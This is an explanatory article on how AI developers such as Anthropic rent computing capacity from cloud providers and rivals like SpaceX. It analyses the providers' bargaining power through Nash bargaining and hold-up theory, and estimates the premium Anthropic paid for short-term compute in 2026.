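# Cloud computing capacity as leverage over AI developers

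## How AI developers obtain computing capacity

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and several of the companies that build the leading models rent the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent almost all of theirs. They rent from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models. Since May 2026 Anthropic has also rented from SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the rival developer xAI. A provider (a company that rents out computing capacity, whether or not it also builds models) could raise a developer's price, serve its own models first or end the contract. How effective a threat to do so would be depends on what else the developer could rent and how soon, and on what else the provider would lose if it lost the customer.

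### Chips, buildings and power

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of servers that hold the chips. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell to many buyers. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. All of these chips do the same basic job of multiplying very large tables of numbers quickly. The data centre also contains memory, cooling equipment, transformers and a dense network of cables that lets thousands of chips work on one problem. "Compute" is the usual word for the chips' processing power, and "capacity" means compute that is ready to use, with the chips installed and the power on.

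To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through chips in batches, and software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Because the chips constantly exchange results, they are normally on one site or a few closely linked ones. Serving users, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. A single request needs few chips, so a developer can spread inference over many sites. Research jobs can wait until demand is lower, but inference needs chips to be free when a customer sends a request.

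AI developers differ in how they divide compute between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A developer that runs short can therefore move chips from research to customers for a while, though this sets back its next model somewhat.

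Counting chips is harder than it sounds, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* the common unit is the H100-equivalent, after an Nvidia GPU:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations of an H100)

Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million.

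The other measure of capacity is electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). Power limits how many chips a site can run, and the power connection stays when the owner replaces the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need power. SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis is consistent with that estimate. It has about 300 megawatts for some 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, or nearly 1,400 watts per chip, and Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts.

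A gigawatt supports more compute over time. OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its compute grew about seventeenfold by Epoch AI's estimate. On those rounded figures, power per H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1. A contract for five gigawatts in 2030 will buy much more computation than the same contract would today.

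### Ways to obtain capacity

Developers commonly rent computing capacity from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Small customers pay by the hour, while leading developers sign contracts that last years and commit them to a minimum spend. Anthropic disclosed its terms in its S-1, the form companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. This is a take-or-pay commitment, so Anthropic must pay the full minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic can leave its Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser because Anthropic may also cancel any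 block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

Fixed payment commitments shift risk onto the developer. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes these payments even though its own customers can leave at any time.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, are newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Many borrow heavily to buy the hardware, so a developer has to consider the provider's credit as well as its own. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing.

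A developer may also rent from a competitor with spare chips. This is attractive because the capacity already exists, so the developer can start using it quickly. The main example is Anthropic's leases from SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

An AI developer that leases chips and places them in a dedicated building can commit to the building and power separately from the chips, which a cloud contract bundles together. Anthropic does this under the name Anthropic Direct, committing to the building and power first and the chips later (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The developer gains control but takes on longer obligations. Anthropic's equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and facility agreements run for twenty, with no cap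 on the fuel costs it must cover.

Owning chips requires the most money upfront and leaves the developer holding them if demand disappoints, but no provider can withdraw them. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta presumably run mostly on their parent companies' machines. Anthropic has barely begun to own its compute. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started.

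### Why supply cannot grow within months

Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. That interval includes several waits, some of which can overlap.

The chips come from a small number of factories, especially those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and they need advanced memory that only a few companies make. Buyers reserve output well ahead. For example, Anthropic's 2026 agreement with AMD for up to 2 gigawatts of chips begins in 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. After delivery, installing the chips and bringing them into operation can take further weeks or months, according to Epoch AI.

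Electricity often takes longer to obtain than hardware. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts uses as much power as a city, and the utility must establish whether its network can carry the load, then build the substations and lines. Some developers avoid this wait by generating power on site. Several of Anthropic's planned facilities rely on their own gas-fired plants, but those need turbines, a fuel supply and air-quality permits, and whoever builds them wants a customer for decades. The data centre itself also needs zoning and environmental approvals, which local opposition can delay.

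Data centre construction times vary widely. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, a record that Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, contrasts with hyperscaler projects, which typically take years and often run late. The site had advantages that others lack, because xAI fitted out an existing factory and powers it largely from its own gas turbines. The case shows that construction need not be the bottleneck when a company already has the chips, a building and a power source other than the grid. Even the largest providers have delays. Sean notes that in October 2026 Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

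Builders also need financing. They usually borrow against the developer's signed lease, so a project depends on the creditworthiness of both companies. Anthropic added a warning to its amended filing that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that contracted capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that financing becomes unavailable. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in a post quoted by Cape Fear Advisors that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk sells capacity in competition with such companies, so his account should be treated with caution, though Anthropic's warning lends it some support.

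The industry is not holding back money that it could use to build faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers' capital spending would be $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI judged that speeding up a build-out of this size would require dramatic economic changes.

These constraints limit total computing capacity, but one developer can still grow much faster than the total by taking over chips that others were using or had left idle. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute does not go to the leading developers, which leaves them room to outbid other users for a few more years. Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX was for existing chips, and was due to give it the use of all of Colossus 1 within a month. For a developer in urgent need, the most important capacity is therefore what already exists and might become available,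 and few companies own it.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google, the largest owner, holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three quarters of Google's compute is its own TPUs, so it depends less on Nvidia than the other four do.

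These are shares of ownership, which correspond only loosely to shares of the rental market. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI made the count, and Google and Microsoft reserve some of their chips for search, advertising, office software and their own models. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers, so it controls more chips than it owns. Epoch AI based its estimates on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they don't cover the large contracts of 2026.

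Epoch AI has separately estimated how much compute the leading developers use, wherever it comes from.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
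| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that it is uncertain which had more capacity. But renting had fairly clearly not left OpenAI short of capacity compared with its rivals. SpaceXAI, which had the most direct control over its hardware, probably had the least hardware. Even a very large developer can be very dependent on providers, because they may be able to take its capacity away.

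### Anthropic in 2026

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the problem of ordering capacity years before knowing how much revenue it would bring. Ordering too little would send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore planned for low growth, near the tenth percentile of what it thought possible. In remarks reported by Axios, Amodei said that revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had prepared for tenfold growth.

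Customers noticed the shortage of computing capacity because Anthropic counted usage more heavily against subscribers' limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon. Anthropic lifted the restriction after gaining access to Colossus 1, and Alderson observed in June that the peak-hour shortage had eased for the time being.

In the third quarter, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill for the period. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines the amended filing in which the company said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The company gave the short-term purchases as one of the two main reasons it went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in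 the third.

Meanwhile, Anthropic signed long contracts with almost every company that had capacity to sell. The Amazon agreement alone covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The SpaceX figure below comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and the figure for Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026).

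| Supplier | What it provides | Size or term of the commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud capacity, including TPUs | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Sean |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Sean |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Sean |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs in SpaceX's data centres | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Forlini |
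| Broadcom | Leased equipment | Five-year leases | Global Data Center Hub |
| AMD | GPUs | Up to 2 gigawatts, from 2027 | Vested Finance |
| Lambda | Neocloud capacity | $34.9 billion depends on a facility lease | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Akamai | Cloud capacity | About $11.6 billion over seven years | Cape Fear Advisors |

Nscale and CoreWeave also supply Anthropic, and Fluidstack develops and operates data centres for it. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the suppliers' filings and found that the prospectus omits Akamai, and that the link with CoreWeave appears only in CoreWeave's press releases and investor material.

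Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) confirms that the total was unchanged when the shares began trading on 19 November. Only $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. About half of the total is due after 2030, with the last payments in 2045.

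Several published totals are smaller because each counts something different. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up the cloud agreements from a single 11-month period, before the S-1 was public. Forlini's $567 billion is the upper end of a range that combines $417 billion of commitments with $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity between 2028 and 2031. The second amount is an estimate for Google TPUs, and Anthropic leaves it out of its own table of obligations. A day later, also in Fortune, Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* used a figure of $441 billion.

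Estimates of the total could differ because Anthropic left it blank in the first version of its S-1. Readers had to work from $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, both as of 30 June, plus about $245 billion from later agreements. These add up to about $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns against simply adding them because the categories overlap. The press total of about $750 billion is between the June subtotal of $587 billion and that sum, so the press may have removed some of the overlap or counted only some of the later agreements.

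Even the official total includes capacity that Anthropic cannot rely on. Of the $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion is for arrangements that one side may still terminate, or that depend on a supplier first finding money, buildings or regulatory approval. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that portion by the end of September 2027, so for most of it the supplier has yet to show that it can deliver.

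## What gives a provider bargaining power

A provider has bargaining power when the developer would lose more than the provider would without a deal, which lets the provider obtain a higher price or better terms. What each side would lose depends on its fallback, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement or an existing one ends. A developer's fallback might be another provider's chips, or tighter limits on its customers while it moves chips from research. A provider's fallback might be another customer, its own models or an idle data centre.

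A provider's bargaining power depends on the alternatives that it and its customers have, which market share does not measure. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it could not charge a developer extra if Amazon and Microsoft offered equally good chips at the same price and on the same date. A small neocloud could charge a great deal in a month when it had the only large block of available chips. A monopolist has bargaining power because its customers have no other seller, but its position is weak if only one customer wants what it sells. Size matters mainly because a large company can go longer without a deal.

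A developer's fallbacks also change with time. Anthropic has to arrange most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has few alternatives for next month and many more for 2028. A provider with spare chips today has an advantage that shrinks as other companies finish their data centres.

### Splitting the gain from a deal

The usual way to turn two fallbacks into a price comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. Nash asked how much each of two people should expect to gain from cooperating when both could benefit. He assumed that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and he set conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. The two would not settle for an agreement if another would leave both better off. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. Removing options they would not have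 chosen does not change the outcome. Nash proved that the only outcome meeting these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. When both sides value the deal in money and can pay each other, they gain equal amounts over their fallbacks.

An invented example shows how it works, with all amounts in billions of dollars for a year. A block of capacity is worth 2.5 to a developer, whose fallback is worth 0.5. The provider could use the chips for its own models, which would be worth 0.6 to it. The developer will pay at most 2.0, because at any higher price it would do better with its fallback. The provider will accept no less than 0.6. Any price in between benefits both, and the Nash solution is the price that maximises

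(2.0 − price) × (price − 0.6)

The maximum is at 1.3, where each side gains 0.7 and the product is 0.49. At a price of 1.0 or 1.6, one side gains 1.0 and the other only 0.4, so the product falls to 0.40. The general rule is

price = (value to developer − developer's fallback + provider's fallback) ÷ 2

If the developer has no fallback, the price rises to 1.55. If the developer keeps its fallback but the provider's own use of the chips is worth only 0.1, the price drops to 1.05. If both changes happen, the price is 1.3 again, but each side would lose 1.2 if the talks failed, instead of 0.7. Two companies that depend heavily on each other may therefore agree on an ordinary price even though both would lose a lot in a dispute.

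When SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, it told investors that it could use its compute for its own AI products, such as the Grok 5 model it was then training, or give outside customers access to some of it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Using the compute itself is SpaceX's fallback if it can't agree on terms with a customer. The less it needs a given block of chips for Grok, the lower the rental price it could accept and still gain.

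Nash's assumption of full information is the hardest to accept here, since both companies have reasons to hide their fallbacks. In the example, a provider that overestimates the developer's need might demand 2.3 and lose the deal. A provider that already serves the developer can make a better guess. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute requirements.

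### When a fallback affects the price

The example treats every fallback as though it counted in full. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) examined this in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* by modelling the haggling itself. Two sides take turns making offers until one is accepted. In one version of the model, they want to settle because delay costs them money, and in the other because the talks might break down. The first offer has to give the other side exactly as much as it would get by refusing and making its own offer. If each round of delay costs both sides 2 per cent of the gain, the side that starts gets about 50.5 per cent. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the outcome in both versions approaches the Nash solution.

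If a company must leave the talks to take an alternative, that alternative changes the price only if it is better than the deal the company would otherwise get. Suppose that neither side earns anything from the capacity or its alternatives while they negotiate. They would then split the full value of 2.5 equally, at a price of 1.25. If the developer threatened to leave for an alternative worth 0.5, the provider could ignore the threat because it would know that staying is worth 1.25 to the developer. If the alternative were worth 1.5, the developer would leave at any price above 1.0, so the provider would have to lower the price to 1.0.

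| Situation | Price if both sides receive their fallbacks during the talks | Price if a side must leave the talks to take its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fallback is worth 0.5, provider's 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Developer has no fallback | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Provider's own use is worth only 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Another customer offers the provider 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Another provider makes an offer worth 1.5 to the developer | 0.80 | 1.00 |

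Each row changes only the fallback it mentions and otherwise keeps the values in the top row.

The more realistic price depends on what each company earns during negotiations. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey, illustrates this with wage talks during a strike, where the payoffs that matter are what the workers and the employer each receive while the strike lasts. By the same logic, what a provider earns by running its own models on the chips during the talks counts in full toward the price, as does what a developer earns by serving customers from other sites. A rival's offer that requires a multi-year contract counts only if it is better than the deal on the table, so a developer gains little by showing its provider a rival's poor offer.

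Patience also affects the price. In the version of the model where delay is costly, each side's share of the gain depends on how much the other side dislikes waiting:

developer's share = provider's impatience ÷ (developer's impatience + provider's impatience)

Impatience here is a discount rate, the rate at which a payment loses value to a company the later it arrives. A developer that is twice as impatient as its provider gets one third of the gain, and a price of 1.25 would rise to about 1.67. This fits a developer that has more demand than chips and loses customers every week. Delay also hurts a provider with idle chips, because they lose value while earning nothing.

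A provider could do better still if it could commit to a final offer. With the original fallbacks, it could demand just under 2.0, and the developer would gain slightly by accepting. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about such threats. A provider that walked away from 1.3 would be left with 0.6 from its own use of the chips, so the developer has good reason to think it is bluffing. The threat is more believable from a provider with many customers, because it might refuse one a discount to keep the others from asking for the same.

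The evidence for these models comes mostly from the laboratory. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the prediction that an alternative is irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually take it. That prediction performed well against the conventional method, which counts every alternative in full. People in experiments have also responded to changes in their no-deal payoffs only about half as strongly as the Nash solution implies. The models are also sensitive to detail. According to the survey, several outcomes become possible if a company can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as it might after a quick call. The formulas are therefore better at predicting which way a fallback might push a price than how far.

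### Hold-up

The discussion so far covers negotiations that happen before either side has spent anything on the project. Once they have invested, their alternatives to a deal change, and one side may be able to exploit the other. In a hold-up, one side demands better terms after the other has made investments that it cannot cheaply move elsewhere.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the problem with the example of a printing press. Its owner installs the press for a publisher that agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 for running it. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher could cut its payment to just over $3,500 and still get its pages printed, because the owner has no better offer. Klein and colleagues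 call the $2,000 difference the appropriable quasi-rent. Without a second publisher, the owner would keep printing for anything above $2,500, so $3,000 would be at risk. The $2,500 is the $1,500 of running costs plus the $1,000 a day that the press would earn if moved elsewhere.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. If the publisher becomes more profitable and cannot quickly find another press, the owner may ask for more than $5,500. The owner could claim that the press has broken down or needs expensive maintenance, which is hard to disprove.

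None of this requires a monopoly. Many press owners may have competed for the original contract, but the problem arises because moving the press afterwards is expensive. The economist Oliver Williamson, on whose work Klein and colleagues build, called this "ex post small numbers opportunism". There may be many possible partners before the contract but only one practical partner after it. Conversely, the owner of something scarce that any customer could use may charge everyone a high price without having a hold over any particular customer.

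Hold-up is most dangerous when the buyer cannot wait. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not. A newspaper has to be printed on the day, but a book publisher plans further ahead and can use a press almost anywhere in the country. For AI developers, serving users is urgent in the way printing a newspaper is, while much research can wait. The same provider could therefore have far more power over a developer that uses its chips to serve customers than over one that uses them for experiments.

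A written contract reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The parties cannot foresee every problem, and a court takes time to enforce even a clear promise. A press owner that threatens to pull out its machine may be acting illegally, but the publisher would lose business while it waited for a ruling. Klein and colleagues cite the manufacturer Westinghouse, which cancelled uranium supply contracts on grounds of "commercial impossibility" and left its customers to sue. Companies therefore rely partly on reputation, since a supplier that exploits one customer may lose future business. This protection is weaker when the immediate gain is large or when customers have no other supplier.

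The fear of hold-up is costly even if no hold-up occurs. Klein and colleagues expect companies to keep standby facilities they would not otherwise need and to avoid specialised investments that would lock them in. A developer takes such precautions when it pays for spare capacity at a second cloud or adapts its software to several types of chip.

Another solution is to own the asset. Klein and colleagues argue that this becomes more attractive as an asset becomes more specialised, because contracts then have more to protect. Ownership also determines who decides matters that a contract doesn't cover. After a power failure, for instance, the owner of a data centre may be free to choose which customer's jobs to restart first. Economists call such powers residual rights of control. If a developer bought the site, it could invest in software for it with less fear of losing access. The drawback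 is that the former owner would have less reason to invest in improving the site. Anthropic has moved part of the way towards ownership by leasing dedicated facilities from partners. According to Forlini, the purpose is to make the company less dependent on suppliers that compete with it.

### Investments that are hard to move

A developer's most obvious specialised investment is in software. Engineers tune a model's core calculations to a chip's memory and arithmetic units, and code tuned to Google's TPUs needs substantial changes before it runs efficiently on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic said its software for dividing work among several types of chip took "years of significant investment" to build.

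Stored data can also make a move expensive. Chips need fast access to training data, saved copies of the model and customers' files, so a developer has to copy all of these before it can work elsewhere. The layout of the network matters most for training, because engineers divide a model among chips according to the speed of the links between them. A new site may need a different division and more testing. Staff also learn one provider's tools and typical faults, and some of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Data only has to be copied once, but a developer that uses two types of chip has to maintain two versions of its code for as long as it uses both.

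Serving customers from a site can also make a developer dependent on it, even if the developer's code and data would be easy to move. If Anthropic lost Colossus 1 without a replacement, it might have to bring back its peak-hour limits, and customers who had built their work around the higher allowance could leave.

A provider ties itself to a developer when it builds for that developer. A campus designed around one customer's chips may need expensive changes before anyone else can use it. Power plants and fuel agreements can run for decades, much longer than most chip leases. If the provider has borrowed against the developer's contract, it must keep repaying the loan after the developer leaves. Standard Nvidia GPUs tie the provider less than specialised chips do, because many more companies would rent them.

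Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX required few deal-specific investments from either side, because xAI had built Colossus 1 for its own models and Anthropic's software already ran on Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX probably had a strong position in May 2026 because it could offer a large block of working chips when Anthropic had few alternatives. The risk of hold-up grew once Anthropic relied on those chips to serve customers. The 90-day notice period limits how long either side can count on the original terms.

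### The premium on short-term compute

Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 at well above its long-term prices, which allows a rough test of these ideas. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent, largely because of the higher prices. That measure excludes stock-based pay and the charges for a donation programme.

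Anthropic did not name the supplier. SpaceX earned $5,028 million in the same quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors note that the two amounts are close but do not conclude that they are the same money. If they are, nearly all of the expensive short-term compute came from SpaceX.

Anthropic did not say how large a premium it paid for short-term compute, but its other figures give an idea of the scale. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. At the second quarter's ratio, the third-quarter compute bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If higher short-term prices caused the whole $1.7 billion difference, the short-term compute that cost $5.0 billion would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term prices, which implies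 a premium of about 50 per cent.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue, according to Nolan, and adding that back lowers the estimate to about 40 per cent. The true figure would be lower still if Anthropic rented more compute for research that does not yet bring in revenue. But Anthropic also said that it had become more efficient in its use of compute, which would make the premium look smaller than it is. Even a 13 per cent premium would cost roughly as much as the quarter's operating loss of $567 million.

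Some of the premium pays for flexibility. Anthropic's own customers can leave at short notice, as Kahn notes, so capacity that it can soon give up is worth more to it than the same capacity under a ten-year contract. Flexible capacity also costs the provider more to offer, because the chips may sit idle between customers. A provider that needs to earn an average of $1.00 per chip per hour, and expects its chips to be idle one hour in six, must charge $1.20 while they are rented, even in a perfectly competitive market. Anthropic similarly gives discounts to business customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. However, SpaceX can also end its arrangement with Anthropic on short notice, and Anthropic would normally expect a lower price in return for that risk.

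Scarcity explains another part of the premium. The number of chips available next month is nearly fixed, so when demand jumps, the price rises until some buyers give up. Anthropic told investors that the market for compute was "intensely competitive" and that it was competing with some of the world's largest technology companies. In such a market, every provider can charge a high price without necessarily having power over a particular developer. If two providers offer the same block for 1.3, the developer loses nothing by turning one of them down. The premium may also partly reflect timing, if Anthropic agreed the prices in some of its long contracts before demand jumped in 2026.

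The part of the premium that scarcity and flexibility don't explain comes from the provider's power over the particular customer. It can be measured with Klein and colleagues' method of comparing the price with the next customer's offer. Suppose long-term capacity costs 0.9, the developer pays 1.3 for short-term capacity, and the next customer would have paid 1.15 for the same chips on the same terms. Of the 0.4 premium, 0.15 would come from bargaining power over the developer and 0.25 from scarcity and flexibility.

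Outsiders can't make this calculation for Anthropic because they don't know what SpaceX's next customer would have paid. Scarcity and flexibility probably account for most of the premium, because many companies wanted Nvidia GPUs in 2026 and Anthropic was buying from several providers at once. Bargaining power probably also played some part, since very few providers could have supplied 300 megawatts of working chips within a month. If so, that power had limits, since Anthropic was still profitable in the third quarter on its adjusted measure, and its profit in dollars was slightly higher than in the second quarter.

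Later prices could help show whether the premium for Anthropic's short-term compute reflects bargaining power or scarcity. Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated facilities open, which will improve its alternatives more than other buyers'. If its short-term prices then fall while other buyers pay as much as before for similar terms, bargaining power was probably part of the premium. If they fall for everyone at once, scarcity is the more likely explanation.

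## The economics of renting capacity to a rival

A provider that also builds models can run those models on its chips or rent the chips to a developer that competes with them. Renting is the better choice when

rental income − running cost > profit from own use + profit lost to the strengthened tenant

Rental income is what the tenant is likely to pay over the period, allowing for the chance that it leaves early. Running cost covers what the provider spends only because the site is operating, mainly on electricity, repairs and staff. Profit from own use is the opportunity cost of renting, the value of the best alternative the provider gives up. For a company with its own models, that includes the sales the chips would support now and later sales from a better model trained on them.

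The last term exists only because the tenant is a rival. With more chips the tenant can serve more customers, and some of them would otherwise have paid for the provider's models:

profit lost = tenant's extra sales × share of them taken from the provider × provider's profit per dollar of sales

Economists call the middle factor the diversion ratio. Suppose a lease lets the tenant sell $10 billion more a year, and the provider would otherwise have made 5 per cent of those sales and kept 40 cents of each dollar as profit. The provider then loses $200 million a year in profit on its own sales. Only sales the tenant could not have made without this lease count as extra. If the tenant could rent similar chips elsewhere a month later, refusing the lease would protect the provider's models for only a month and might lose it years of rent.

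The loss also raises the lowest rent the provider can accept. In the earlier bargaining example, the provider could earn 0.6 by using the chips itself, and the Nash solution put the price at 1.3. If renting also reduced the earnings from the provider's own models by 0.3, the provider would need at least 0.9, and the price would rise to 1.45. A rival would therefore pay more than an unrelated company with the same needs. If the loss were 1.5, the provider would need 2.1, which is more than the developer would pay, so they would not reach a deal.

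### Why building costs drop out

The rule leaves out what the provider spent on the site, which is a sunk cost. Once the data centre is running, that money is gone whether the provider rents the chips out, uses them or switches them off, so it cannot affect which choice is best. A company that paid $9 billion for a site should rent it out for $1 billion a year after running costs if its next best use would earn half that, even if it never recovers the $9 billion. The chips' resale value is not sunk, and selling them counts as another alternative use.

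A provider should build a new site only if it expects the income over the life of the chips to cover the building, the chips, the running costs and the interest. A very profitable lease on an existing site is weak evidence for building another, because the rent may reflect a shortage that ends before the new site opens.

### Why Colossus 1 was spare

SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, gaining the Grok models and two data-centre sites in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. xAI had built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok, but by May SpaceX was training its next major model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes.

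*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Data took too long to travel between them, the network equipment was ageing, and Colossus 1 mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. *SpaceX*, in the newsletter robonomics, puts the mix at about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s.

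These faults are serious for training because the chips have to wait for the slowest among them each time they exchange results, so one old chip or slow link can hold up thousands of others. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel through ten miles of optical fibre, many times longer than it takes to cross a building. SpaceX's newer sites use only Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which avoids the mismatch.

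The same faults matter much less for inference, because each request needs only a few chips. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, wrote in May that the company would use Colossus for inference. So the site was worth more to Anthropic than to a company that wanted it for training.

Constantin concludes that SpaceX rented out the site because it could not make the site work for its own models, not because it had surplus capacity. But the technical problems explain only why SpaceX did not train there. A site that can serve Claude's users could also have served Grok's, and Grok did not have enough users. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research estimated that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year when Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic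 ‘evil’ 3 months ago*. Alderson also suspects that demand for Grok fell well short of what xAI planned for.

xAI also had fewer people to use the chips. Dong Jing (董静, 2026), in *合计700亿美元！*, a Chinese news article, relays a report by The Information that the team responsible for the first and largest stage of training had shrunk from more than twenty people to fewer than five by mid-May. SpaceX's own account in the prospectus was that the leases let it "monetize unused compute capacity" while keeping the option to take the capacity back for its own projects.

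### The leases and the motives for them

SpaceX announced the lease to Anthropic on 6 May 2026 and disclosed the price two weeks later. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By then the lease covered part of Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1.

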